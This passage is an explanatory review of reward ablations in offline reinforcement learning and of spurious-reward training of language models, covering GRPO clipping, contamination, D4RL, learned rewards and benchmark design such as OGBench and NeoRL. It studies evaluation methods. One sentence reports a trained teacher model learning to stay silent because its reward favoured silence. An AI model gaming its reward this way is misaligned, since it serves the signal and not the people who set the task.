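| Model | Score before training | Random or incorrect rewards | Answers with code | Accuracy with code / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | large gains | 65% | 60.9 / 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | gains, slower with random | 54% | 52.6 / 17.2 |
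| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | clear gain with incorrect | 92% | 39.9 / 61.5 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4 | flat or lower | 98% | 21.0 / 40.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0 | roughly flat | 0 | |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | Shao and colleagues report −6.4 with random | 0 | |

Trained with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B came to use code in up to 95.6% of its answers. Across the different rewards, an average of 58% of its improvement came from questions where it switched from plain language to code. Simply making it begin each answer by announcing a Python solution raised its score by 15 points, while the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. But code doesn't explain all of the improvement. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers containing code, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect reward worked as well as before on MATH-500.

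They trace the effect of random rewards to clipping in GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so random rewards push every answer up as often as down. Clipping ignores a push once a token's probability has moved too far in that direction. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 10% stops receiving upward pushes above 12%, but downward pushes continue. A token that starts at 90% would have to pass 108%, which is impossible, so upward pushes are never ignored. Clipping therefore favours whatever the model already tends to write. In runs without clipping, accuracy went up or down by chance.

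### Contamination, prompts and other explanations

The gains are smaller when measured from a higher starting score. According to Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, *Spurious Rewards* and several similar papers under-reported how well their models did before training. A short review by Graphcore Research, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, compares the reported starting score of 49.4% with 64.3% in another evaluation. Measured from the higher score, random rewards would add about 6 points and correct ones about 14, though the two evaluations used different settings. Shao and colleagues themselves found, in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that a meaningless prompt raised the model's score by 19.4 points without training.

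Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes much of the apparent improvement to the model adapting to the prompt format and recalling answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that training with spurious rewards triggers the retrieval of stored answers. Shao and colleagues' results fit this account. On AIME 2025, a competition whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, the rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

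Contamination does not explain every gain from spurious rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they also helped Llama on two of the paper's reasoning tasks, where the model almost never wrote code. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable, but that this alone does not improve its answers. They also offer an explanation for gains in uncontaminated settings.

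*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) ran the most extreme test. It trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2, from a family that had gained little in the original study, on questions made of random tokens, with rewards assigned by coin toss. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was sharply different without the instruction. The training questions contained no mathematics, so the ability must have come from the starting model, but it is still unclear how much of it was reasoning and how much was recall. By February 2026, Shao and colleagues had revised their abstract to say that such gains need not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

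### What earlier data supply without a coverage constraint

In both settings, the behaviour can come from earlier data. Pretraining gave Qwen2.5-Math a useful way of answering, much as the policy behind the hopper's medium recordings had already learned to hop. Models without a similarly accessible skill gained little, and an agent trained on the random hopper recordings learned to stand but not to hop. A good score after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward produced the behaviour, and training with wrong rewards is an easy way to check.

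The two cases use different training algorithms. GRPO does not solve a constrained problem or assign low value to behaviour outside the pretraining data. The model learns from answers it has just written, and clipping limits each update but not how far the model can move over many updates. When Shao and colleagues gave every answer a reward of 0, the model did not change, because no answer scored above its group's average. By contrast, a hopper trained on zero rewards with a pessimistic algorithm still learns to stay up, because the end of each recording acts as a penalty.

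A consistent wrong reward is also more dangerous online. When Shao and colleagues rewarded any answer containing the word "python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers within 20 training steps. This happened to suit the model, which was better with code. Cohen and colleagues' teacher learned just as readily to stay silent because its reward favored silence, despite an explicit limit on how far it could depart from the original model.

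## Measuring how much a score depends on the reward

An ablation study removes one part of a system and measures what changes. In a reward ablation, researchers retrain the same algorithm on the same dataset with wrong rewards, then score the resulting agent on the true reward. If the score hardly changes, the reward contributed little to it. Li and colleagues recommend running this test alongside the normal one, to separate what an agent gains by maximizing reward from what it gains by staying within the behavior that good data covers.

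The test produces several scores, and researchers differ in which wrong rewards they use and how they combine the results. On the hopper medium-replay data without falls, ATAC's score drops by 22 points when random labels replace the true reward and by 51 when negated rewards do. ATAC therefore does fairly well with an uninformative reward, but a misleading one can lower its score much further.

### Zero and constant rewards in AWR

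Shin and colleagues replaced the rewards in 17 D4RL datasets with zeros or with the dataset's average reward. They tested four algorithms, but their table of results covers only one, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), with three seeds per score. AWR chooses the policy π that maximizes

average over recorded steps of log π(a | s) × exp[(R − V(s)) / T],

where R is the return the recording collected from that step onwards, V(s) is the average return from state s, and T is a positive constant. The exponential is the weight on each recorded action. When every reward is zero, R and V(s) are both zero and every weight is exp(0) = 1. That leaves the average of log π(a | s), which is exactly what behaviour cloning maximizes.

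A constant reward has a different effect if some runs end early. Suppose every step earns 1, and two runs pass through the same state, one with 10 steps left and the other with 20. Without discounting, their returns from that state are 10 and 20, and the average is 15. With T = 5, AWR weights them by exp(−1) = 0.37 and exp(1) = 2.72, so the longer run gets more than seven times as much weight. Shin and colleagues note that terminal states leak information in this way.

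Their hopper scores fit this explanation. The constant reward beats zeros on all five hopper datasets, scoring 129.8 against 29.1 on the random data. On halfcheetah, where all runs have the same length, neither is consistently better. A constant reward is therefore not a neutral baseline for data where some runs end early. Zeros are neutral for AWR, but a pessimistic algorithm given zeros can still learn from where the recordings stop.

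### The degradation percentage

Shin and colleagues summarize each dataset with the formula

degradation = max(true − best, 0) / (true − worst) × 100%.

"True" is the score with the true reward, and "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest of three other scores: AWR with the constant reward, AWR with zero reward, and a policy that acts at random. The table includes 11 of the 17 datasets. The locomotion scores are raw returns.

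| Dataset | Published degradation (%) | Random policy | True reward | Constant | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 87.3 | 49.5 | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| maze2d-medium | 86.3 | 44.8 | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| flow-merge-random | 57.7 | 117.0 | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| halfcheetah-random | 20.0 | −285.8 | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 2.5 | −285.8 | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 |
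| hopper-random | 0.0 | 18.3 | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 |
| hopper-medium | 0.0 | 18.3 | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 |
| hopper-expert | 0.0 | 18.3 | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 |
| kitchen-complete | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| kitchen-mixed | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| kitchen-partial | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

For maze2d-umaze, the formula gives (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5) = 47.9/54.9, which is 87.3% allowing for rounding. In the recordings, a ball travels to one random goal after another, so copying them does not bring it to the goal used for scoring. For hopper-medium, training with the constant reward scores higher than training with the true one, so the numerator and the degradation are both 0.

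The results for the kitchen tasks, in which a robot arm handles objects such as a kettle and a microwave, fit the formula less well. Kitchen-complete and kitchen-partial have identical printed scores but degradations of 25% and 0%. Rounding could explain this difference, since the formula would give about 25% if the true reward scored 0.33 on kitchen-complete and the best alternative scored 0.25. Rounding cannot explain kitchen-mixed, where the constant reward scores 0.5 and the true reward 0.3. The formula gives 0% for any scores that round to those figures, but the printed degradation is 16.7%, so one of the printed numbers is probably wrong.

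Shin and colleagues kept datasets with a degradation above 20% for their work on learned rewards. Five of the 17 qualified: the two mazes, flow-merge-random (a traffic task), halfcheetah-random and kitchen-complete. Halfcheetah-random is borderline because its printed scores give 19.98%. The 2021 workshop version used a 25% threshold, which would exclude halfcheetah-random and leave kitchen-complete exactly at 25%.

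The percentage also depends heavily on which wrong reward is used. With zeros alone, the degradation on hopper-random would be 90% instead of 0%. Including the random policy also distorts the result. On flow-merge-random, the random policy scores 117.0, well above AWR with either wrong reward, so the formula measures the gap between AWR's score with the true reward and the random policy's score. Switching to zeros lowers AWR's score by 74.7 points, but the formula's numerator is only 43.3.

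A degradation of 0% can also mean that the algorithm failed with every reward. On hopper-expert, AWR scores 571.7 with the true reward, or about 18 on the normalized scale, where the recorded behaviour scores 108.5. Shin and colleagues conclude that trivial rewards often lead to expert performance on expert data. Li and colleagues' results support that conclusion, but these AWR scores do not.

### Estimating the bias of a dataset

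Li and colleagues use the same kind of test to measure positive data bias. Their estimate is

Ĵ / max{Ĵ − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0},

where Ĵ is an estimate of the best possible score and each J is the true score of an agent trained with that wrong reward. Earlier, ε stood for the most true return an agent can lose while staying inside the data and doing well on the data reward. This estimate replaces ε with the shortfall of the worst of the three agents, as a fraction of the best score, and takes the reciprocal.

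If we take 100 as the best score, ATAC's lowest wrong-reward score on hopper-medium, 91.5, gives an estimate of 100/(100 − 91.5) = 11.8. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, its lowest is 41.0, which gives 100/(100 − 41.0) = 1.7. On hopper-expert, all the wrong-reward scores exceed 100, so the estimate is infinite.

Shin and colleagues' formula uses the best alternative, since they want to know whether any trivial reward is good enough. Li and colleagues use the worst, because their definition of bias concerns the most misleading reward in a class. Their estimate also leaves out the score with the true reward, so it doesn't measure how much that reward helped. The last column of the next table adds this comparison for ATAC, using the control run with the falls deleted for hopper-medium and hopper-medium-replay.

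| Dataset | Lowest score with a wrong reward | Estimated bias | True reward's gain over zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-expert | 110.7 | infinite | 0 |
| hopper-medium | 91.5 | 11.8 | −6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 48.1 | 1.9 | 34 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 41.0 | 1.7 | 45 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 41.4 | 1.7 | 8 |
| halfcheetah-random | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

The two halfcheetah datasets with an estimate of 1.7 have it for different reasons. On medium-expert, the true reward adds 45 points because the data contain a fast gait and a slow one. On medium, it adds only 8, and the agent scores poorly mainly because the recorded policy was mediocre. A low estimate can therefore mean that the reward matters a lot or that the data contain little good behaviour. On halfcheetah-random, where ATAC scores 2.2 with every reward, the low estimate reflects ATAC's failure to learn.

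The estimate also depends on the algorithm, although it is named as if it were a property of the dataset alone. On hopper-medium, ATAC gives 11.8, CQL gives 1.6, and CQL with a larger network gives 1.2. CQL trains badly on this dataset once the falls are removed, even with correct labels.

High values are unstable too. Raising or lowering ATAC's lowest hopper-medium score by two points would change the estimate to 15.4 or 9.5, whereas the same change on halfcheetah-medium-expert would move that dataset's estimate by less than 0.1. The infinite value for hopper-expert depends on using 100 as the best score, and with 112 it would be 86.

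The estimate can also err in either direction, so it is not a bound on the true bias. The three wrong rewards may not include the most misleading one, and leaving that one out would make the data look more strongly biased than they are. Training errors have the opposite effect. The hopper and walker2d estimates also describe well-tuned agents on datasets with the falls deleted, not the datasets that other researchers download.

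### When a learned reward looks better than it is

Reward ablations matter most in research on learned rewards. In preference-based learning, an annotator compares pairs of short clips, and a reward model learns to give the preferred clip a higher total reward. The model then labels the whole dataset, and an offline algorithm trains on those labels. Researchers often judge the reward model by the final agent's score.

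Comparing reward models by the scores of agents trained on them works only if those scores depend on the reward. Suppose one reward model recovers 90% of the gap in score between training with zero rewards and training with the true reward, and another recovers 50%. If the gap is 60 points, the two agents' scores differ by 24 points. If the gap is 5 points, they differ by only 2, which is easily lost in the variation between seeds. Both agents then also score nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, so both reward models look excellent.

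Shin and colleagues' own results show this. They tested five ways of choosing which clips to compare and reported scores on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and AWR with the true reward gets 100. The table gives scores for the constant and zero rewards on the same scale.

| Dataset | Constant | Zero | Learned rewards, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 13 | 10 | 61 to 94 |
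| maze2d-medium | −16 | −11 | 44 to 86 |
| halfcheetah-random | 80 | 80 | 84 to 114 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 97 | 95 | 94 to 103 |
| hopper-medium | 104 | 83 | 89 to 94 |

The best learned reward scores 94 on both maze2d-umaze and hopper-medium. On maze2d-umaze, this score is strong evidence of a good reward model because the constant reward scores only 13. On hopper-medium, however, the constant reward beats all five learned rewards. Halfcheetah-random passed the 20% test, but an all-zero reward still scores 80 there.

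The mazes also make the results from human participants more convincing. In a pilot study with six participants, the best method scored 122.6 on maze2d-medium. AWR scores 134.6 there with the true reward and only 34.5 when all rewards are set to zero, so the best method came close to the first score and far exceeded the second.

Another way to show that a reward matters is to train on the same recordings with different goals. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random runs of a cart with a pole hinged to it. Every run lasted 200 steps, so run length could not reveal the task. They then used preferences to learn one reward for balancing the pole and two for spinning it in opposite directions.

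| Behaviour | Average steps out of 200 in the recordings | Average steps out of 200 for the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| balancing | 23 | 111 |
| spinning clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| spinning anticlockwise | 72 | 190 |

The learned rewards must have caused the differences between the three behaviours, because a tendency to stay inside the data cannot by itself explain different behaviours from one dataset.

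### Datasets chosen with wrong rewards

In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and colleagues built new datasets because D4RL scores can be high even with wrong rewards. For each of eight Meta-World tasks, they saved everything an agent experienced while learning online, stopping when its success rate was near 50%. They then trained IQL on each dataset with the true, zero, random and negated rewards. The next table gives success rates in per cent. The last two columns are for agents trained on rewards learned from 500 comparisons labelled using the true reward. One uses a standard reward model and the other uses the paper's method, LiRE, which sorts clips into ranked lists to get more information from each comparison.

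| Task | True reward | Zero | Negated | Standard reward model | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| button-press-topdown | 88 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 67 |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 56 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 79 |
| sweep-into | 79 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 49 |
| box-close | 93 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 52 |
| dial-turn | 75 | 16 | 2 | 50 | 79 |
| lever-pull | 98 | 1 | 0 | 51 | 96 |
| sweep | 98 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 78 |
| drawer-open | 100 | 26 | 0 | 98 | 99 |

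On average, IQL succeeds 86% of the time with the true reward and 10% with zeros. Random labels do about as badly. The drops are similarly large on three more Meta-World datasets, which mix expert and random behaviour, and on three datasets from the DeepMind Control Suite. On the suite's walking task, the return falls from 840 to 190 with zeros and to 29 with negated labels. The paper gives no numerical threshold for accepting a dataset, but the choice would hardly matter, because Shin and colleagues' formula, applied to the three wrong rewards, gives at least 68% for all 14 datasets.

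These results are almost the reverse of Li and colleagues' on Meta-World, where IQL averaged 69% with the true reward and 70% with every reward set to zero. Li and colleagues recorded a competent controller, whereas Choi and colleagues' data include an agent's early failures, so imitating all of it works badly. A reward ablation on one Meta-World dataset is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same task.

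On the first three tasks in the table, the standard reward model does no better than all-zero rewards, and doubling the number of comparisons to 1,000 barely helps. This failure would not be visible on a dataset where all-zero rewards do well. The score with the true reward is a reference point that other rewards can beat. On button-press-topdown-wall, LiRE beats it by 23 points, perhaps because its rewards are easier to learn from.

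Choi and colleagues used the same IQL settings for every type of reward, so their ablation avoids the tuning problem in Li and colleagues' experiments. But IQL with zero rewards is close to behaviour cloning, so the ablation mainly shows that imitation fails on these data. Choi and colleagues did not test a more pessimistic algorithm, which might learn more from these data without a reward.

### Recent work on learned rewards

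Some newer papers include the check. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Bıyık report IQL's scores with true and zero rewards on each of 12 D4RL datasets. They tested five ways of learning a reward from up to 60 preference comparisons. The reward models differed markedly in how well they predicted new preferences, but the agents trained on them performed about equally well. Zhou and Bıyık note that other studies have also found only a loose connection between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting agent's performance.

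Part of the reason may be that training with zero rewards and training with true rewards give similar scores on several of the 12 datasets, so averaging over all of them hides differences between the reward models. Weighting each dataset by the gap between those two scores would be one way to test this. The paper does not claim that its more accurate reward models produce better agents.

Yang and colleagues instead avoid most of the problem by using exploratory data from Yarats and colleagues. An agent that only stays within such data should learn little about any particular task, although a run with zero rewards would test this more directly. Exploratory data can still favour one behaviour by accident, for example if a robot's body makes some movements much easier than others.

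The check matters even more in tests of robustness to mistaken preferences. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports how well agents perform as the share of wrong human preferences varies, and uses IQL with the true reward as a reference. In such a test, an agent that ignores its reward looks perfectly robust, because mistakes in the labels cannot affect it. A high score despite many mistakes is therefore evidence of a good method only where an agent trained with every reward set to zero does badly.

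Choi and colleagues' noise test meets that condition. On lever-pull, LiRE trained with 30% of the preferences wrong still beat an unranked reward model trained with none wrong. Training with zero rewards succeeds only about 1% of the time on that task, so the recordings alone cannot account for LiRE's result.

### Measures that need no training

A full reward ablation takes a lot of compute because every wrong reward needs its own training runs. Li and colleagues leave finding a measure that doesn't require training to future work. No established measure of this kind seems to exist yet, but there are partial substitutes.

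Li and colleagues plot the length of each recorded run against its score, which takes almost no computation. For hopper-medium, the plot is nearly a straight line, which suggests that an agent could do well just by staying upright. The plot can't detect other kinds of bias. For example, the halfcheetah expert runs all have the same length, so their plot shows no pattern, even though an agent can learn from them without a reward.

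Researchers can also compare a learned reward directly with the true one. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* reports the correlation between the two, and Choi and colleagues plot one against the other for individual clips. This tests the reward model without training an agent, so a favourable dataset cannot inflate the result. But it doesn't measure how much an agent's score on that dataset depends on the reward, and the correlation can be high even when the learned reward has a few large errors that an agent would exploit.

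In a small problem with known rules, a researcher can calculate exactly how much the score depends on the reward by subtracting the worst true return from the best among policies that stay inside the data. For the hospital robot, the difference is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 when the data cover all three routes and 0 when they cover only the corridor. For a continuous-control robot, finding the worst policy inside the data is itself an offline RL problem, which a researcher can try to solve by training on negated rewards.

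For some algorithms, behaviour cloning can replace the zero-reward run and takes less work. It gives the zero-reward result exactly for AWR and approximately for IQL, and many papers already report it. It doesn't work for a strongly pessimistic algorithm. On hopper-medium, behaviour cloning scores 53 and ATAC with zero rewards scores 94, so a researcher who compared ATAC only with behaviour cloning would credit the reward with about 30 points that ATAC can get without it.

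## Reading and designing offline RL benchmarks

Papers on offline RL usually rank algorithms by their scores after training on the true reward. A higher score may not mean that an algorithm learns better from rewards. Li and colleagues warn that a favourable dataset can give some algorithms a hidden advantage, because those algorithms already do well without the reward. A ranking in their D4RL results shows the problem.

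### One ranking worked through

On the hopper medium data, ATAC scores 84.8 to IQL's 57.4 with the true reward, and 94.0 to 53.1 with every reward set to zero. The lead is larger with zero rewards, so the lead with the true reward cannot show that ATAC makes better use of the reward.

The zero-reward runs used data without the falls, so the fairer comparison is with true-reward runs on the same data, where ATAC leads by 88.1 to 43.0. To estimate how much of a gap between algorithms A and B comes from the reward, subtract what each scores without it:

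(A with true reward − A with zeros) − (B with true reward − B with zeros).

This gives (88.1 − 94.0) − (43.0 − 53.1) = 4.2 points, with a standard error of about 8. The reward may therefore account for none of the 45-point gap, and probably accounts for less than half. Most of the gap is in how long the robots stay up. With zero rewards, ATAC's hopper lasts nearly all of the 1,000 steps and IQL's lasts 539.

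The halfcheetah medium-expert data, which mix a fast gait with a slow one, give a different picture. Behaviour cloning scores 67.9 on them.

| Algorithm | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 94.8 | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 |
| ATAC | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| PSPI | 86.7 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 42.2 |
| Decision transformer | 78.8 | 81.1 | 79.6 | 78.3 |
| CQL | 75.2 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |

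ATAC and IQL both score much lower without the true reward, so their high scores depend on it. It is less clear which of them uses it better. IQL scores higher with the true reward, but ATAC gains 7 points more than IQL over training with zero rewards, and 23 points more over training with random ones. Over training with negated rewards, IQL gains 6 points more. A large gain can also come from a poor starting point. With zero rewards, ATAC scores 21 points below the clone, so nearly half of its gain over that score only makes up the loss.

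The same dataset is a poor test of how much CQL and the decision transformer rely on rewards. When trained with zero rewards, both outscore the clone, and neither does better with the true reward. CQL does respond to the labels, since negated rewards cut its score to 42.4, but the decision transformer's score hardly changes with any of them. Whether a score reflects the reward therefore depends on both the algorithm and the dataset, so a reward ablation of one algorithm cannot establish this for another.

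### What a score can support

People use benchmark scores to support several claims, each of which needs its own comparison.

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent performs well | Its true return, at settings chosen without access to that return |
| It improves on its data | The recorded policies without their random noise, and behaviour cloning |
| Its score depends on the reward | The same algorithm and data with wrong rewards, and with the true reward if the researchers changed how episodes end |
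| It would follow a different reward | The same recordings, relabelled for another task that they cover |

An agent's improvement on its data is easy to overstate. Recorded policies often include random noise, and an agent can score higher just by leaving the noise out. *NeoRL* (2021), a benchmark meant to resemble real applications, therefore compares algorithms with a deterministic version of the behaviour policy. A similar problem arises with mixed data, where the average is lower than the best recorded policy's score. The halfcheetah medium-expert recordings average 64.4, but their expert half averages 88.1. With the true reward, all five algorithms beat the overall average, but only ATAC and IQL beat the expert average.

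The claim that an agent will follow a different reward is stronger than the claim that it depends on the current one. ATAC scores 91.5 on the hopper medium data after training on negated rewards, although those labels penalise hopping. This result shows robustness if the labels were a mistake, but it is a failure if the user wanted the robot to stay put. A single score cannot be evidence of both robustness to the labels and responsiveness to them.

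Setting a new task on old recordings directly tests whether an agent responds to its reward. Shin and colleagues recorded a simulated point robot travelling between random places in a maze, then learned a reward from a person who preferred counter-clockwise laps. No recording contained a complete lap, but the trained agent drove laps by joining pieces of different trips. Copying the recordings or staying within the data would not favour laps over other routes.

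The recordings have to cover the new task, at least in pieces. For example, an agent could not learn to run backward from Yarats and colleagues' recordings of a cheetah running forward.

### When performance is enough

The source of a good score doesn't matter to someone who only needs a working robot if the robot will do the task it was tested on, its training data are the same data that produced the score, and somebody can check the finished agent before relying on it. Under those conditions, they can use a hopper that stays up because its training data contain no falls.

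Most readers of a benchmark, however, are choosing an algorithm for their own data. The hospital robot from the section on broader data, for example, has recordings of the corridor route only. Two algorithms both earn 0.6 there, although one of them ignores its rewards. The hospital then adds recordings of the courtyard and the basement. With correct labels, the algorithm that uses rewards now earns 0.9, while the other may earn 0.9, 0.6 or 0.2, and a reader could not have predicted this from their equal scores on the corridor data.

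The same difficulty arises if the user later changes the reward, or if a new recording policy keeps the failures that an automatic cut-off used to remove. A reward ablation also indicates whether reward labels are worth paying for. A team using ATAC on data like the hopper medium set could spend that money on something else.

### Building a dataset that needs its reward

Recordings of equal length remove the simplest clue to which runs went well, but a dataset that tests the use of rewards also has to contain distinct behaviours that earn different returns. Every run in the halfcheetah expert data lasts 1,000 steps, yet ATAC scores almost as well with every reward set to zero (92.4) as with the true reward (94.0), because the recordings contain little except good running. Shin and colleagues found that rewards mattered most in highly varied data and in data recorded for several tasks.

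The reward should also favour a behaviour other than the most common one. Suppose 90% of the hospital recordings go through the basement and 10% through the courtyard. A clone that copies the most common route earns 0.2, whereas an agent that uses correct rewards can earn 0.9. But if there are too few courtyard recordings, a pessimistic algorithm will avoid that route for lack of evidence. Designers could publish several versions with different proportions, so that users can see how much evidence each algorithm needs before it chooses the courtyard.

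Using one dataset for several tasks makes it harder for an agent to succeed by luck. If a maze has five goals in separate dead ends, an agent that always heads for the same one succeeds on only one of the five tasks. The designer can test every algorithm on all five tasks without collecting new data.

The documentation should record how each run ended, because a single "finished" flag does not show whether the robot fell, succeeded, ran out of time or was stopped by an operator. The dataset should also include the actual state after the last action, which D4RL omits.

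Li and colleagues hope that researchers will design some benchmarks with positive data bias and some without it. Researchers could make a useful pair by recording one policy twice, once with early stops and once at full length. If the two versions held similar amounts of data, the difference between an algorithm's two scores would show how much the algorithm benefits from the stopping rule.

### OGBench

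Some newer benchmarks already have several of these features. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides 85 datasets in which simulated robots cross mazes, dribble a ball, move cubes or press buttons, along with a drawing task. In the main version, the data have no rewards. The agent receives a goal state and has to reach it in as few steps as possible. Its score is its success rate over five preset pairs of starting and goal states.

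The maze datasets come in three types. In the "navigate" data, a noisy expert travels to one random goal after another. The "stitch" data contain only short trips, so an agent may have to join as many as eight of them. In the "explore" data, the robot receives a new random direction every ten steps, with a lot of noise added to its actions. For the robot-arm tasks, scripts move random cubes or press random buttons.

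All runs within a dataset have the same length. For an ant-shaped robot in a medium-sized maze, they last 1,000 steps in the navigate data, 200 in the stitch data and 500 in the explore data. Test episodes end when the agent reaches its goal, but recorded runs continue, so their length doesn't indicate success. The places where recorded runs stop are also unlikely to reveal the goal, because other runs probably pass through the same places.

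Researchers who want an ordinary reward can use the single-task versions, which fix one goal and relabel the data with rewards. The reward at each step is minus the number of unfinished subtasks, so in a maze it is −1 until the robot reaches the goal. Each locomotion and manipulation dataset has five goals, which gives 410 such tasks in total. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes a set of 50 that earlier studies commonly use.

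Wrong rewards should hurt performance much more on these tasks than on the hopper. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching the goal after 100 steps is worth −63 and never reaching it is worth −100. Replacing the rewards with zeros makes both outcomes worth 0. Negating the rewards makes them worth 63 and 100, so wandering forever becomes the better choice, and the recordings contain plenty of wandering. In Li and colleagues' Meta-World data, by contrast, failed runs stopped at the time limit, so pessimism could lower their estimated value.

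This is a prediction, and Park and colleagues report no runs with wrong rewards that would test it. A researcher could test it by training one agent for each of the five goals and evaluating every agent on all five tasks, which gives 25 scores instead of five and needs no extra training. If agents succeed 60% of the time on their own task and 15% on the others, then about 45 percentage points of their success rate depend on having the right reward.

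The scores on the other tasks are worth measuring because an agent can succeed by accident. A robot that travels through the whole maze may pass every goal, and a run counts as a success as soon as the robot touches the right one. In the button puzzles, random pressing is far more likely to hit the target in the smallest puzzle, which has 512 patterns, than in the largest, which has 16.8 million.

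### Why goals need a different ablation

In the main version of OGBench there is no column of rewards to replace. The algorithms make their own training signal by taking a state from the data and treating it as the goal. For a state s and goal g, the usual reward is

r(s, g) = 0 if s is the goal, and −1 otherwise.

Setting this reward to zero does not remove the task. GCIVL, a relative of IQL for goal-reaching, imitates each recorded action with the weight

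exp(α[V(s′, g) − V(s, g)]),

where s′ is the next state, V estimates how quickly the agent can reach the goal, and α is a positive constant. With zero rewards, V is zero everywhere and every weight is 1. If the goals come from later in the same recording, what remains is goal-conditioned behaviour cloning (GCBC), which learns to take the actions that preceded arrival at g. The agent still knows where it should go, and it has examples of how others got there.

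Besides GCBC, two of the six algorithms that Park and colleagues tested have no explicit reward. Contrastive RL (CRL) learns to distinguish states that followed an action from randomly chosen ones. Quasimetric RL (QRL) learns a distance between states, with consecutive states one step apart.

A more informative ablation changes the goal. The simplest version gives the trained agent one goal and scores it on another, which requires no retraining. If the success rate hardly falls, the agent was not using the goal. A stricter version trains a new agent on goals taken from unrelated recordings, so that the goal carries no information about the recorded action. GCBC provides an intermediate comparison by measuring how well an agent does when it copies actions with the right goal but does not estimate values.

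Park and colleagues publish GCBC results for every dataset. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of those datasets. GCIQL is the goal-reaching version of IQL. HIQL learns values much as GCIVL does, but uses them to train two policies, one that picks intermediate targets and one that reaches them.

| Dataset | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a large maze, navigate | 24 | 16 | 34 | 91 |
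| Ant in a medium maze, explore | 2 | 19 | 13 | 37 |
| Ant with a ball, open arena, stitch | 24 | 21 | 2 | 15 |
| One cube | 6 | 53 | 68 | 15 |
| Puzzle with nine buttons | 2 | 6 | 95 | 12 |

Copying alone does badly on four of these datasets, where the best algorithm beats it by 35 to 93 points. On the ball task, copying scores highest, so a good result there would be weak evidence of value learning. On the large maze, GCIVL scores 16 and HIQL scores 91, though they learn values in nearly the same way. Most of the gap must therefore come from how they turn values into actions, so a low score does not prove that an algorithm failed to learn from its training signal.

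The choice of goals can affect a ranking too. D4RL tests a single goal in the large ant maze, and GCIQL beats QRL there by 64 to 37 on one dataset and by 55 to 38 on another. OGBench tests five goals in the same maze, and QRL wins by 75 to 34 on its navigate dataset. Park and colleagues take this as a warning against testing a single goal. But the datasets also differ, and the D4RL ones were tailored to their one goal, so the comparison cannot show whether the goals or the data changed the ranking. Testing the agents trained on D4RL data on all five goals would separate the two effects.

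OGBench includes the scripts that produced its data, so researchers can also vary coverage deliberately. Park and colleagues varied the noise added to an expert's actions in the one-cube task, and success fell from 99% to 6% when they added none. They conclude that coverage may deserve much higher priority than optimal behaviour when collecting data for goal-reaching. This fits the earlier finding that broad data help when the labels are right, because the algorithm here computes the labels from the states themselves.

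### NeoRL and NeoRL-2

Other benchmarks use narrower data to be more realistic. According to *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026), NeoRL collects data with cautious policies, as a company with real equipment would. The paper tests its method on NeoRL's versions of halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d, using data from low-, medium- and high-quality policies.

Narrow data are harder for many algorithms, but they may make the reward less important. If a cautious policy has only one competent way to stay inside the data, an agent can find it with almost any reward labels, as on the hopper medium data. Hopper and walker2d episodes also normally end after a fall, which could add a length bias. NeoRL offers each dataset in sizes of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 trajectories. Reward ablations at all three sizes would show whether algorithms rely more on the reward with more data.

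Its successor, NeoRL-2, has tasks inspired by industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes delayed effects, outside disturbances and limited data as the benchmark's main difficulties. The paper's method scored best on four of the seven datasets. The strongest existing algorithm was TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to TD3.

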